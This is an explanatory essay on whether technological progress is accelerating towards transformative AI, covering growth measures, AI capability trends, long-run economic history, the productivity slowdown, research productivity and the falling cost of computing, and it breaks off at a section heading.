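# Is technological progress accelerating toward transformative AI?

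## What would it mean for technology to speed up?

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make or do with a given amount of labour, money and material. Its modern pace dates from the industrial revolution, and economists have long argued over whether that pace is still rising, has levelled off or has begun to fall. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, has made this debate more important. Some researchers expect AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One reason they give is that computers, and the AI systems that run on them, improve far faster than most other things people make. They also expect fast computers and capable AI to speed up research, including research on AI.

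It is hard to tell whether technology is speeding up. The forum post *Do we have a technological growth problem?* grants that "faster than ever" and "not as fast as it used to" both sound plausible at first. It leans towards the view that progress is slowing, but expresses uncertainty about how anyone could tell which is true. Patent counts are a poor guide because they also rise when inventors become more eager to file. The difficulty comes partly from the data and partly from loose use of the word "faster".

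### Level, growth rate and acceleration

A technology's level is a measure such as the number of calculations a dollar buys or the amount of wheat a hectare yields. Its growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a given time, and acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. A technology can be at a high level but growing slowly, or growing fast without accelerating. World income per head has risen about 16-fold since 1800, according to the same forum post, after centuries of near-stagnation. That averages about 1.4% a year, which hardly anyone would notice from one year to the next.

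Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is often easier to picture than a percentage. Under exponential growth it stays constant. A quantity that doubles every 24 months grows about 41% a year throughout, and after 20 years, or ten doublings, it is 1,024 times as large as it began. To someone living through it, this may still feel like acceleration, because the tenth doubling adds more than the previous nine put together. The growth does accelerate in units added per year, but not in percentage terms.

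Now suppose that the first doubling also takes 24 months, but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before: 24 months, then 19.2, then about 15.4, and so on. These intervals form a geometric series whose sum is 24 / (1 − 0.8) = 120 months, so any number of doublings would fit within ten years.

| Doublings completed | Size relative to the start | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 20% shorter |
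|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 240 | 107 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 480 | 119 |

Mathematicians call the second pattern hyperbolic growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. A hyperbolic curve can describe a stretch of history well, but no real quantity reaches infinity, so the pattern must break before that date. The curve can't be used to predict what will break it or when.

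Acceleration can also take milder forms, such as a growth rate that steps up once and then stays at its new value, which leaves the curve exponential but steeper. Telling these shapes apart takes a long run of data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to recent measures of AI ability. On the measures that showed a speed-up, several of the faster shapes predicted new data about equally well.

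### Why a claim of acceleration has to name its scale

The same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another, as two common measures of AI show. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each AI model. The time horizon, developed by the research non-profit METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

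*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the ECI and compared its scores with METR's time horizons. A straight line related the capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In the paper's formula, the time horizon equals exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, so adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which makes the time horizon 7.6 times longer each year and doubles it roughly every four months. (The paper's main text rounds this to about five.) Progress in the same models therefore looks like a straight line when plotted as capability scores and a steepening curve when plotted in hours.

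Acceleration means something different on each of these graphs. On the index, it means more points per year. On time horizons, it usually means a shorter doubling time, although in raw hours even exponential growth with a constant doubling time counts as acceleration. The results can differ even when analysts take logarithms first. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, while the growth rate of METR's time horizons increased by 40% in October 2024.

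There is reason to doubt that any of these scales is the natural one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than its step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. At least in that range, equal multiples of task length are not equal amounts of progress, and a series of quick doublings may show little improvement.

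### Yardsticks for technology as a whole

Progress in computing is usually measured by performance per dollar, the number of operations a given sum of money buys. People often confuse this with Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the speed or price of the computing they do. The law is an empirical pattern rather than a law of nature. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

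Economists cannot directly measure technology across a whole economy, so they infer it from output. Their usual proxy is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), summarising a Brookings Institution report, describes it as the key driver of changes in productivity growth, where productivity is output per hour of work. The standard calculation starts with output growth and subtracts the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income. If output grows 3%, capital 4% and labour 1%, and capital earns a third of income and labour the rest, then capital accounts for 1.33 points of growth and labour for 0.67. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity.

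A leftover of this kind includes the effects of everything the other terms miss. Better management, a change in regulation or an error in the statistics can all raise it. It can also miss real improvements. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP figures overlook free digital goods and quality gains in personalised services. A technology could therefore improve people's lives considerably while barely raising measured productivity.

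Research productivity is the growth rate that a given amount of research effort produces. If a technology improves by 10% a year with 1,000 researchers, and still by 10% a year with 2,000, its growth rate has not changed but research productivity has halved.

### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which an AI technology passes if it meets any one of these conditions:

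- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be a broader term than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, or "superintelligence", which far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments extremely well could qualify even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. But the change it brought about would have to be very large. Open Philanthropy later explained that it meant a change larger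 than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, judged by six measures of human well-being and empowerment, whereas most readers had assumed something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences.

Another definition uses a number instead of a historical comparison. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives the world economy to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* cites a roughly comparable jump with the Industrial Revolution, when typical growth rates rose from 0.3% to 3%, and a scenario by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI raises them from 3% to 30%. An economy doubles in about 230 years at 0.3% growth,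 about 23 years at 3%, and under three years at 30%.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines "explosive growth" more strictly, as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use a lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they define AI as transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

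The same AI system could count as transformative under one of these definitions but not another. The first two of Karnofsky's conditions concern what AI *could* do, so a laboratory might meet them well before growth statistics changed. The economic definitions are easier to check, but AI can meet them only once people use it widely, and they would exclude a transformation that came through surveillance or weapons without changing growth.

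### How progress can be staggering and slow

People who call technological progress staggering and people who call it slow are often making different comparisons, and both can be right.

Computing power that doubles every two years grows 1,024-fold in 20 years, while an economy that grows 3% a year gets about 1.8 times larger. Both can happen at once because computing is one of the economy's many inputs, and cheap calculation does little by itself to lower the cost of laying bricks or caring for the sick.

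A technology can also be invented long before it is widely used. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Information technology began to drive a surge in productivity only in the mid-1990s, as Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023) recounts. The spread of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use is called diffusion. Two people can date progress from the same invention decades apart if one goes by the first working version and the other by the effect on output.

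Total progress can hold steady or rise while progress per researcher falls. If a field quadruples its scientists and doubles its yearly discoveries, discoveries come twice as fast, but each scientist makes half as many. Only the fall in discoveries per scientist gives reason to worry about what happens once the number of scientists stops growing.

Finally, how far a technology has come is a separate question from how far it can still go. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They did not present this as a forecast and accepted that data alone cannot rule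 out continued exponential growth.

Their ceiling now looks too low. An S-curve of the type they used is steepest at half its ceiling. The best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the fit implies a limit of between three and four hours. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5, from late November 2025, has a time horizon of 289 minutes, though with a very wide margin of error (109 to 1,225 minutes). Nguyen and Fithian, who rebuilt METR's chart up to its last point in May 2026, still describe the growth as exponential. However, the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as a true exponential, so past growth is weak evidence about how much growth remains.

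### From cheaper computing to AI that helps build AI

The argument that faster computers will lead to transformative AI has several steps, and any step may turn out weaker than the one before it. It begins with cheaper computing, which lets scientists run larger simulations and analyse more data. This speeds up their work only to the extent that calculation was slowing it down. In a chapter highlighted by Agrawal and colleagues, the economist Ben Jones argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the pace of innovation.

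Cheaper computing also lets developers train larger AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the reasoning behind Cotra's forecasts: computing gets cheaper every year, the economy grows, and AI companies receive a growing share of it, so eventually one can afford a training run that is out of reach today. These factors multiply. If every year a dollar bought 40% more computing and developers doubled their budgets, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would grow 2.8-fold annually. Better methods help further by reducing the computing needed for a given result.

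More capable AI can then assist research, both in other sciences and in AI itself. Using AI for AI research creates a research feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The speed of progress in this loop also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If each improvement speeds up the search for the next one by more than the added difficulty slows it, doubling times shrink, as in the second column of months in the table above. If the two effects balance, growth stays exponential. If the added difficulty outweighs AI's help, progress slows down even though AI is doing a growing share of the work.

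## Has technological progress been speeding up or slowing down?

Over the very long run, technological progress has sped up enormously. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took thousands of years. But in the United States and other rich countries, productivity has grown more slowly over the last fifty years than it did in the middle of the twentieth century. Few people dispute either fact, but they disagree about what kind of acceleration the long record shows and whether the recent slowdown means that technology has become harder to improve.

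### Population and ideas

For most of history, better tools and crops made people more numerous rather than richer, so population is a rough measure of the level of technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) compiles estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The growth rates below come from its figures, and the doubling times are calculated from those rates.

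| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980s | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where p is population and g is the research productivity of one person. The second assumption, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that when technology improves, population rises until income per head falls back to subsistence. If land earns a third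 of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

Together these assumptions make the population growth rate proportional to population, so a world of 200 million people grows at twice the percentage rate of a world of 100 million. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. Kremer's data fit it well. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

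Some other cause could produce the same correlation, so Kremer also looked for a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If larger populations invent faster, the larger landmasses should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next with 0.36, then Australia with 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. This result is suggestive, but the sample is very small, and the regions differed in many ways besides size, including climate and the animals people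 could tame.

The relationship broke down in the twentieth century. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% a year by the time Roodman wrote. Kremer attributes the decline to rising incomes, since richer people have fewer children. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population data and extended it to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Their equation fitted the past very well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of its publication.

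### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Population stops capturing all technological progress once people also get richer, so researchers turned to world output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described output since two million BC as a few periods of exponential growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the economy gradually approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry. This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters.

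Hanson then estimated how fast the economy might double in a further growth mode by dividing 6.3 years by the size of the earlier speed-ups, and got between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote of days rather than weeks and called the evidence weak. It is very weak, because he had only three earlier speed-ups to go on, and for one of them he had to compare the spread of human hunters with the growth of animal brains. The part of his model that we can already check has not done well either. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and the next doubling took 19, so the economy has not moved towards a 6.3-year doubling time.

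Roodman returned to the smooth curve but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate of world output is roughly s × y^B, plus a constant and the shocks, where y is output and he estimates s and B from the data. Growth is exponential if B is zero and speeds up as the economy gets bigger if B is positive. Using figures back to 10,000 BC, he put B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In the fitted model, output goes to infinity in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

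Roodman concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It might grow far faster, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because that would violate the laws of physics. He also points out that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. More output pays for more people, capital and ideas, which raise output again. The standard models produce constant growth only because economists build it in as an assumption.

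Recent growth has not followed Roodman's curve. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. By his estimate, a doubling of output should have raised the growth rate to about 5.4%, but economists now treat 2–3% as normal. He acknowledges that American income per head has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. He adds in his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. This one may too. But if two centuries of steady growth at the frontier can count as a temporary departure from the curve, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

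A further problem is that many of the early figures are little better than guesses. No one recorded world output in 5000 BC, so the economist Brad De Long estimated ancient output from ancient population. As Hanson (2000) explains in a later version of his paper, De Long relied on a simple relation he had noticed between population growth and income per head, which held at the incomes people had between about 1850 and 1950. De Long had only three population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, and Hanson replaced them because he considered them "forty year old speculations from a single source".

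The main data sets also overlap. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only two serious attempts to estimate world economic growth over the long run, De Long's and the Maddison Project. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, who had taken most of his from a 1978 work by McEvedy and Jones. Angus Maddison also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Studies that appear to confirm one another may therefore rest on the same guesses. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that the data before modern times are too poor to show a smooth acceleration, and that a few separate jumps would explain the record just as well.

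Kremer partly answers this by pointing out that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the pattern he found, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes growth up to the next date look too fast. And although estimates of early growth rates may be wrong by a large factor, the rates were certainly tiny, so growth since the industrial revolution has still been far faster than anything before it. But the data cannot settle the shape of the curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* acknowledges that the record could come from continuous acceleration or from a new mode of growth that began around 1800. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, because a smooth hyperbola implies that a further speed-up is due about now, while a history of jumps gives no date for the next one.

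### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate doubles about every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate does double every decade, a century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the starting rate, which roughly matches his figure.

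The premise that progress is accelerating is hard to test because "progress" here has no unit. Kurzweil supported it partly with the falling price of computing, which is measurable but covers only one technology. He also used lists of milestones, from the origin of life through the first tools to the personal computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrink. Critics argue that the choice of milestones produces this pattern, because people know recent history in more detail and so list more milestones from it.

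Roodman recounts an older example of this problem. In 1947, François Meyer inferred a law of acceleration in human history from four dates: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40% of the one before. Adding the invention of writing, around 3200 BC, makes the first two gaps 1,300 and 2,650 years, which breaks the pattern. Kurzweil's lists were much longer, but a longer list is still biased if its compiler remembers the recent past better. His argument adds little to the evidence from population and output, where someone at least tried to count the same thing at every date.

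### The slowdown since the 1970s

Economists who say that progress has slowed mostly mean in the United States since about 1970. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University made the fullest case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, reports his main figures. Output per hour grew 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, grew 1.89% a year in the earlier period and closer to 0.5% afterwards, except between 1994 and 2004, when it grew faster. Over fifty years, growth of 1.89% a year multiplies productivity by about 2.5, compared with less than 1.3 for growth of 0.5%.

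Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, give a similar history in finer steps.

| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | well over 2% |
| 1948–1973 | about 2% |
| 1973–1995 | about 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | 2% or more at times |
| Years after the 2008 financial crisis | well below 1% |

The history of inventions fits these numbers. The Roots of Progress compares the fifty years to 2025 with the fifty years to 1925. The recent period brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. The earlier one brought the telephone and radio, as well as electric power, the internal combustion engine, cars, aeroplanes, the first synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and public health based on the germ theory of disease. American energy use per person grew for over a century but has been flat since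 about 1970. Like Kurzweil's, this comparison uses selected milestones and is open to the same criticism. But people should remember recent inventions better, so any bias would make the slowdown look smaller.

Cowen and Southwood argue that uncounted benefits from free online services do not explain the productivity slowdown. They point out that people do pay for these services, through phones and internet subscriptions, and that earlier inventions such as penicillin were also worth far more to people than they cost. According to a summary of *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* on the forum LessWrong, they also note that productivity slowed just as much in countries with small technology sectors and that the slowdown began in 1973, before the digital economy existed. Some measurement errors make growth look faster than it was. Unpaid work at home was worth about 37% of American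 GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2017, so part of the growth in measured output came from work moving out of the home, where the statistics had never counted it.

A better objection is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of technology. Cowen and Southwood point to inventions it misses. A painkiller that lets people go back to work shows up as more labour, and new devices for a hospital's surgeons show up as more capital. If these errors stayed the same size over time, they would cancel out in comparisons between periods. But ideas may increasingly reach the economy through equipment and trained workers, in which case the measure would understate recent progress. However, growth in GDP per head has also slowed, and that figure doesn't depend on dividing output between capital, labour and ideas.

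The slowdown also concerns output per head in rich countries. Cowen and Southwood stress that total world output has recently grown by 3–4% a year, probably faster than in any earlier century, because China, India and others have been catching up. Inventions also spread between countries much faster now. On average, spindles took 130 years to reach other countries after their invention in 1779, the telegraph 46 and the internet six. Billions of people have therefore seen their lives change faster than ever while the most advanced economies slowed down.

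In 2016 José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, collected trends in many individual technologies and found no general slowdown. In Nintil's later *The Great Stagnation*, he accepts that total factor productivity has stagnated but sees no break in the technological trends around 1970. Batteries and solar panels have kept improving, and biologists can now sequence the genes of single cells, a technique that did not exist before 2009. He suggests that research may be working as well as ever, but that failures elsewhere, such as in institutions or housing regulation, may be keeping its results from reaching the economy.

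Ricón acknowledges that a collection of improving technologies cannot show whether fewer new ones are appearing. Such a collection also favours technologies that survived. The price of solar panels can be plotted because firms kept making them, but there is no such curve for supersonic passenger travel, which ended with Concorde in 2003. Ricón and Gordon can still both be right, because economy-wide productivity depends on what people buy as well as on how fast each technology improves. Clancy writes in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, that the economist Dietrich Vollrath traced much of the American slowdown since 2000 to causes with little connection to technology, including the shift of spending towards services and workers' growing reluctance to move. If Vollrath is right, the productivity figures overstate how much technology has slowed.

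### More researchers for the same growth

Steady improvement in a technology can hide a growing effort to keep it going. Economists separate the two with an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The equation is true by definition, because research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) makes it informative by measuring growth and research effort separately for a range of industries, products and firms.

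Bloom and colleagues usually counted researchers by dividing spending on research and development by a scientist's wage. Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. By this measure, it has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half of the money goes on equipment, the industry employs only 500 scientists in each year, but those in 2000 have four times as much to spend on equipment. Bloom and colleagues are therefore testing whether a research budget that keeps pace with scientists' wages can sustain a constant growth rate, which is a milder test than critics often suppose. In almost every case, it could not.

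| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of research | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistor density | Spending divided by wages | Same growth rate took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s |
| Crops | Yields | Spending divided by wages | Growth continued only because research expanded greatly |
| Medicine | Years of life saved | Clinical trials or scientific articles | Fewer years saved per trial or article |
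| Firms | Sales, staff, sales per employee, market value | Spending divided by wages | The same percentage growth took more and more research on average |
| US economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | Spending divided by wages | The same growth took more and more research |

Chips are the clearest case because their density grew at a nearly constant rate. If density kept doubling every two years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to one-eighteenth of its starting level. Over roughly 43 years, that is a decline of ln(18)/43, or about 6.7%, per year (Bloom and colleagues estimate 6.8%). At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every decade to keep density growing at the same rate.

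Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. Clancy cites work on firms in China and Germany, and a study of many countries and industries between 1996 and 2015 that found declines, with some exceptions. The number of new drugs per research dollar has also fallen. Clancy concludes that constant percentage growth in technology has almost always required increasing research effort. He adds that even people who reject Bloom and colleagues' interpretation mostly agree about the data.

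### Have ideas really become harder to find?

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as a constant rate of success. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed about the same while yields rose steadily by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 towards 150. Annual growth therefore fell from 1.5% to about 1%. Research productivity fell by a third when measured by percentage growth, but stayed the same when measured in bushels.

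The economist Brad DeLong objected to percentages as soon as an early draft appeared. In DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, he called it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. By his count chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Why should it surprise anyone that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two? (The draft put the increase in researchers at 25-fold.)

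The published figures partly support him. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in 43 years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Measured by transistors added per year, each researcher achieved about 165,000 times as much at the end as at the start. But percentage growth is still the right measure for some questions. If incomes are to keep growing by 2% a year, technology has to keep improving by some percentage a year, and the number of researchers needed for that has been rising.

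DeLong's point also applies to the productivity slowdown. The Center for Global Development's *Is The Rate of Global Progress at a Peak?* reports that the economist Thomas Philippon studied 23 advanced countries over 129 years and found that total factor productivity usually rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Growth rates would then fall over time even if nothing had gone wrong. On Gordon's figures, if American productivity had kept rising after 1970 by the same absolute amount each year as it did on average between 1920 and 1970, its growth rate would have dropped from 1.89% to about 1%. It actually dropped to around 0.5%. Additive growth would therefore explain much of the slowdown, but not all of it.

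Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel raised a different objection, which Clancy discusses. They argue that progress comes mainly from inventing new kinds of technology. Horse breeding may have run into diminishing returns, but people stopped needing faster horses once they had cars. This objection applies to the figures for chips and corn, since each follows a single product. Medicine is a better test because antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy are all counted by the years of life they save, and research productivity still fell. Company sales would also reflect any new kind of product, although a firm can increase its sales by entering a larger market without inventing anything.

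In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) linked patents to American firms over 46 years to study separately how research produces patents and how patents contribute to a firm's growth. They found that patents per researcher had risen, the connection between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable, and the part of growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If they are right, Bloom and colleagues measured a real fall in growth per researcher but wrongly attributed it to ideas getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, which makes it less likely that patents per researcher rose only because firms became keener to file them. Their result agrees with Vollrath's account of the slowdown and with Ricón's suspicion that the problem lies outside the laboratory, but it is less relevant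 to chips or corn, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly.

Others have looked for a decline in science itself. Michael Park and colleagues (2023) scored some 45 million papers and several million patents by how "disruptive" they were. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the older work it built on, and low if they cite both. Average scores fell steeply after 1945, and news reports presented this as proof that science was running out of big ideas. Critics led by Vincent Holst replied in 2024 that much of the fall came from faulty records. A paper with no references listed in the database automatically gets the highest possible score, because no later paper can be counted as citing both it and its references. Older records are more likely to have this gap, and most of the decline disappeared when the critics removed those papers. Park's team maintains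 that a decline remains after allowing for this. Until someone settles the matter, the measure is poor evidence of a slowdown. Clancy lists other measures without this flaw. Before the 1970s, for example, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in science rewarded work from the previous 20 years, and the share is now closer to half. That could mean that recent discoveries matter less, or that the committees have a longer backlog of work to reward.

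Research productivity may be falling, but no one has shown that the decline is inevitable. Clancy notes that each further percentage gain may be inherently harder, but that weaker institutions, an ageing scientific workforce or the pressure to collect citations could also be responsible. The economic historian Joel Mokyr doubts that inventors are running out of easy discoveries. He compares scientific advances to ladders that bring higher fruit within reach, as Conversable Economist relates from his Nobel lecture, published in July 2026. The laser, for example, became a tool in chemistry, geology and archaeology, and it helped physicists detect gravitational waves. Even with such advances, progress can require much more effort, as the chip figures show. The industry drew on decades of new science and still needed 18 times as many researchers.

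Growth can accelerate even while research productivity falls. An equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed in the early 1990s shows why, and Kremer used it to generalise his own model. The growth rate of technology equals g × p / A^(1 − φ), where g is a constant, p is the number of people doing research, A is the level of technology and φ (phi) describes how much existing knowledge helps with further discovery. If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so a fixed number of researchers produces less and less growth. If their number grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n / (1 − φ). For that rate to keep rising, the research workforce has to grow faster and faster. Roodman similarly argues that output can accelerate despite falling returns to research, as long as enough of the extra output goes back into people,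 capital and further research.

For most of history, population growth increased the supply of new ideas. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That link broke when rising incomes began to lead to smaller families. Rich countries have since kept their research workforces growing by educating more people and moving more of them into research. The Center for Global Development expects this to get harder as world population nears its peak and education levels off. It also sees much wasted talent, since children from the richest 1% of American families are ten times as likely to become patent holders as children from the poorer half. But using that talent would provide only a one-time increase in the number of researchers. AI could have a more lasting effect if it can do research itself, because people could then expand the research workforce by building more computers,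 and growing output would again fund a growing supply of ideas.

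## How fast is computing improving?

The supply of computing grows when chips improve, people buy more of them or programs use them better, and these changes happen at very different rates. Figures for AI often combine all three. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Chips have improved far more slowly than that, and most of the increase came from spending more money.

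### Two centuries of cheaper calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of computing costs, with prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly what a person can do by hand, adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. Adjusted for inflation, a unit in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand.

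An index that links many different speed tests could easily accumulate errors over so wide a range. To check his index, Nordhaus had a PC timed on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was about 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test, compared with 410 billion on his index.

Nearly all of the fall in cost came after a break in the trend around 1944. Before then, computing improved by about 3% a year, which was probably no faster than the economy as a whole. Nordhaus gives the later rates in logarithmic form. His figure of 64% a year for the period after 1980 means that the cost drops by 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47%, over the year, so a dollar buys about 1.9 times as much computing. The table converts his rates for each decade into doubling times and adds a recent figure for AI chips from Epoch AI.

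| Period | Years for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 1.7 |

AI chips are therefore getting cheaper about as fast as mainframes did in the 1950s and 1960s, and much more slowly than computers did in the 1990s. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus measured how fast whole computers did standard tasks, while Epoch AI uses the top speed listed on each chip's specification sheet. But Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also found a slowdown. After allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing, they concluded that the cost of computation fell at its long-run rate until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since.

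### Why processors stopped getting faster

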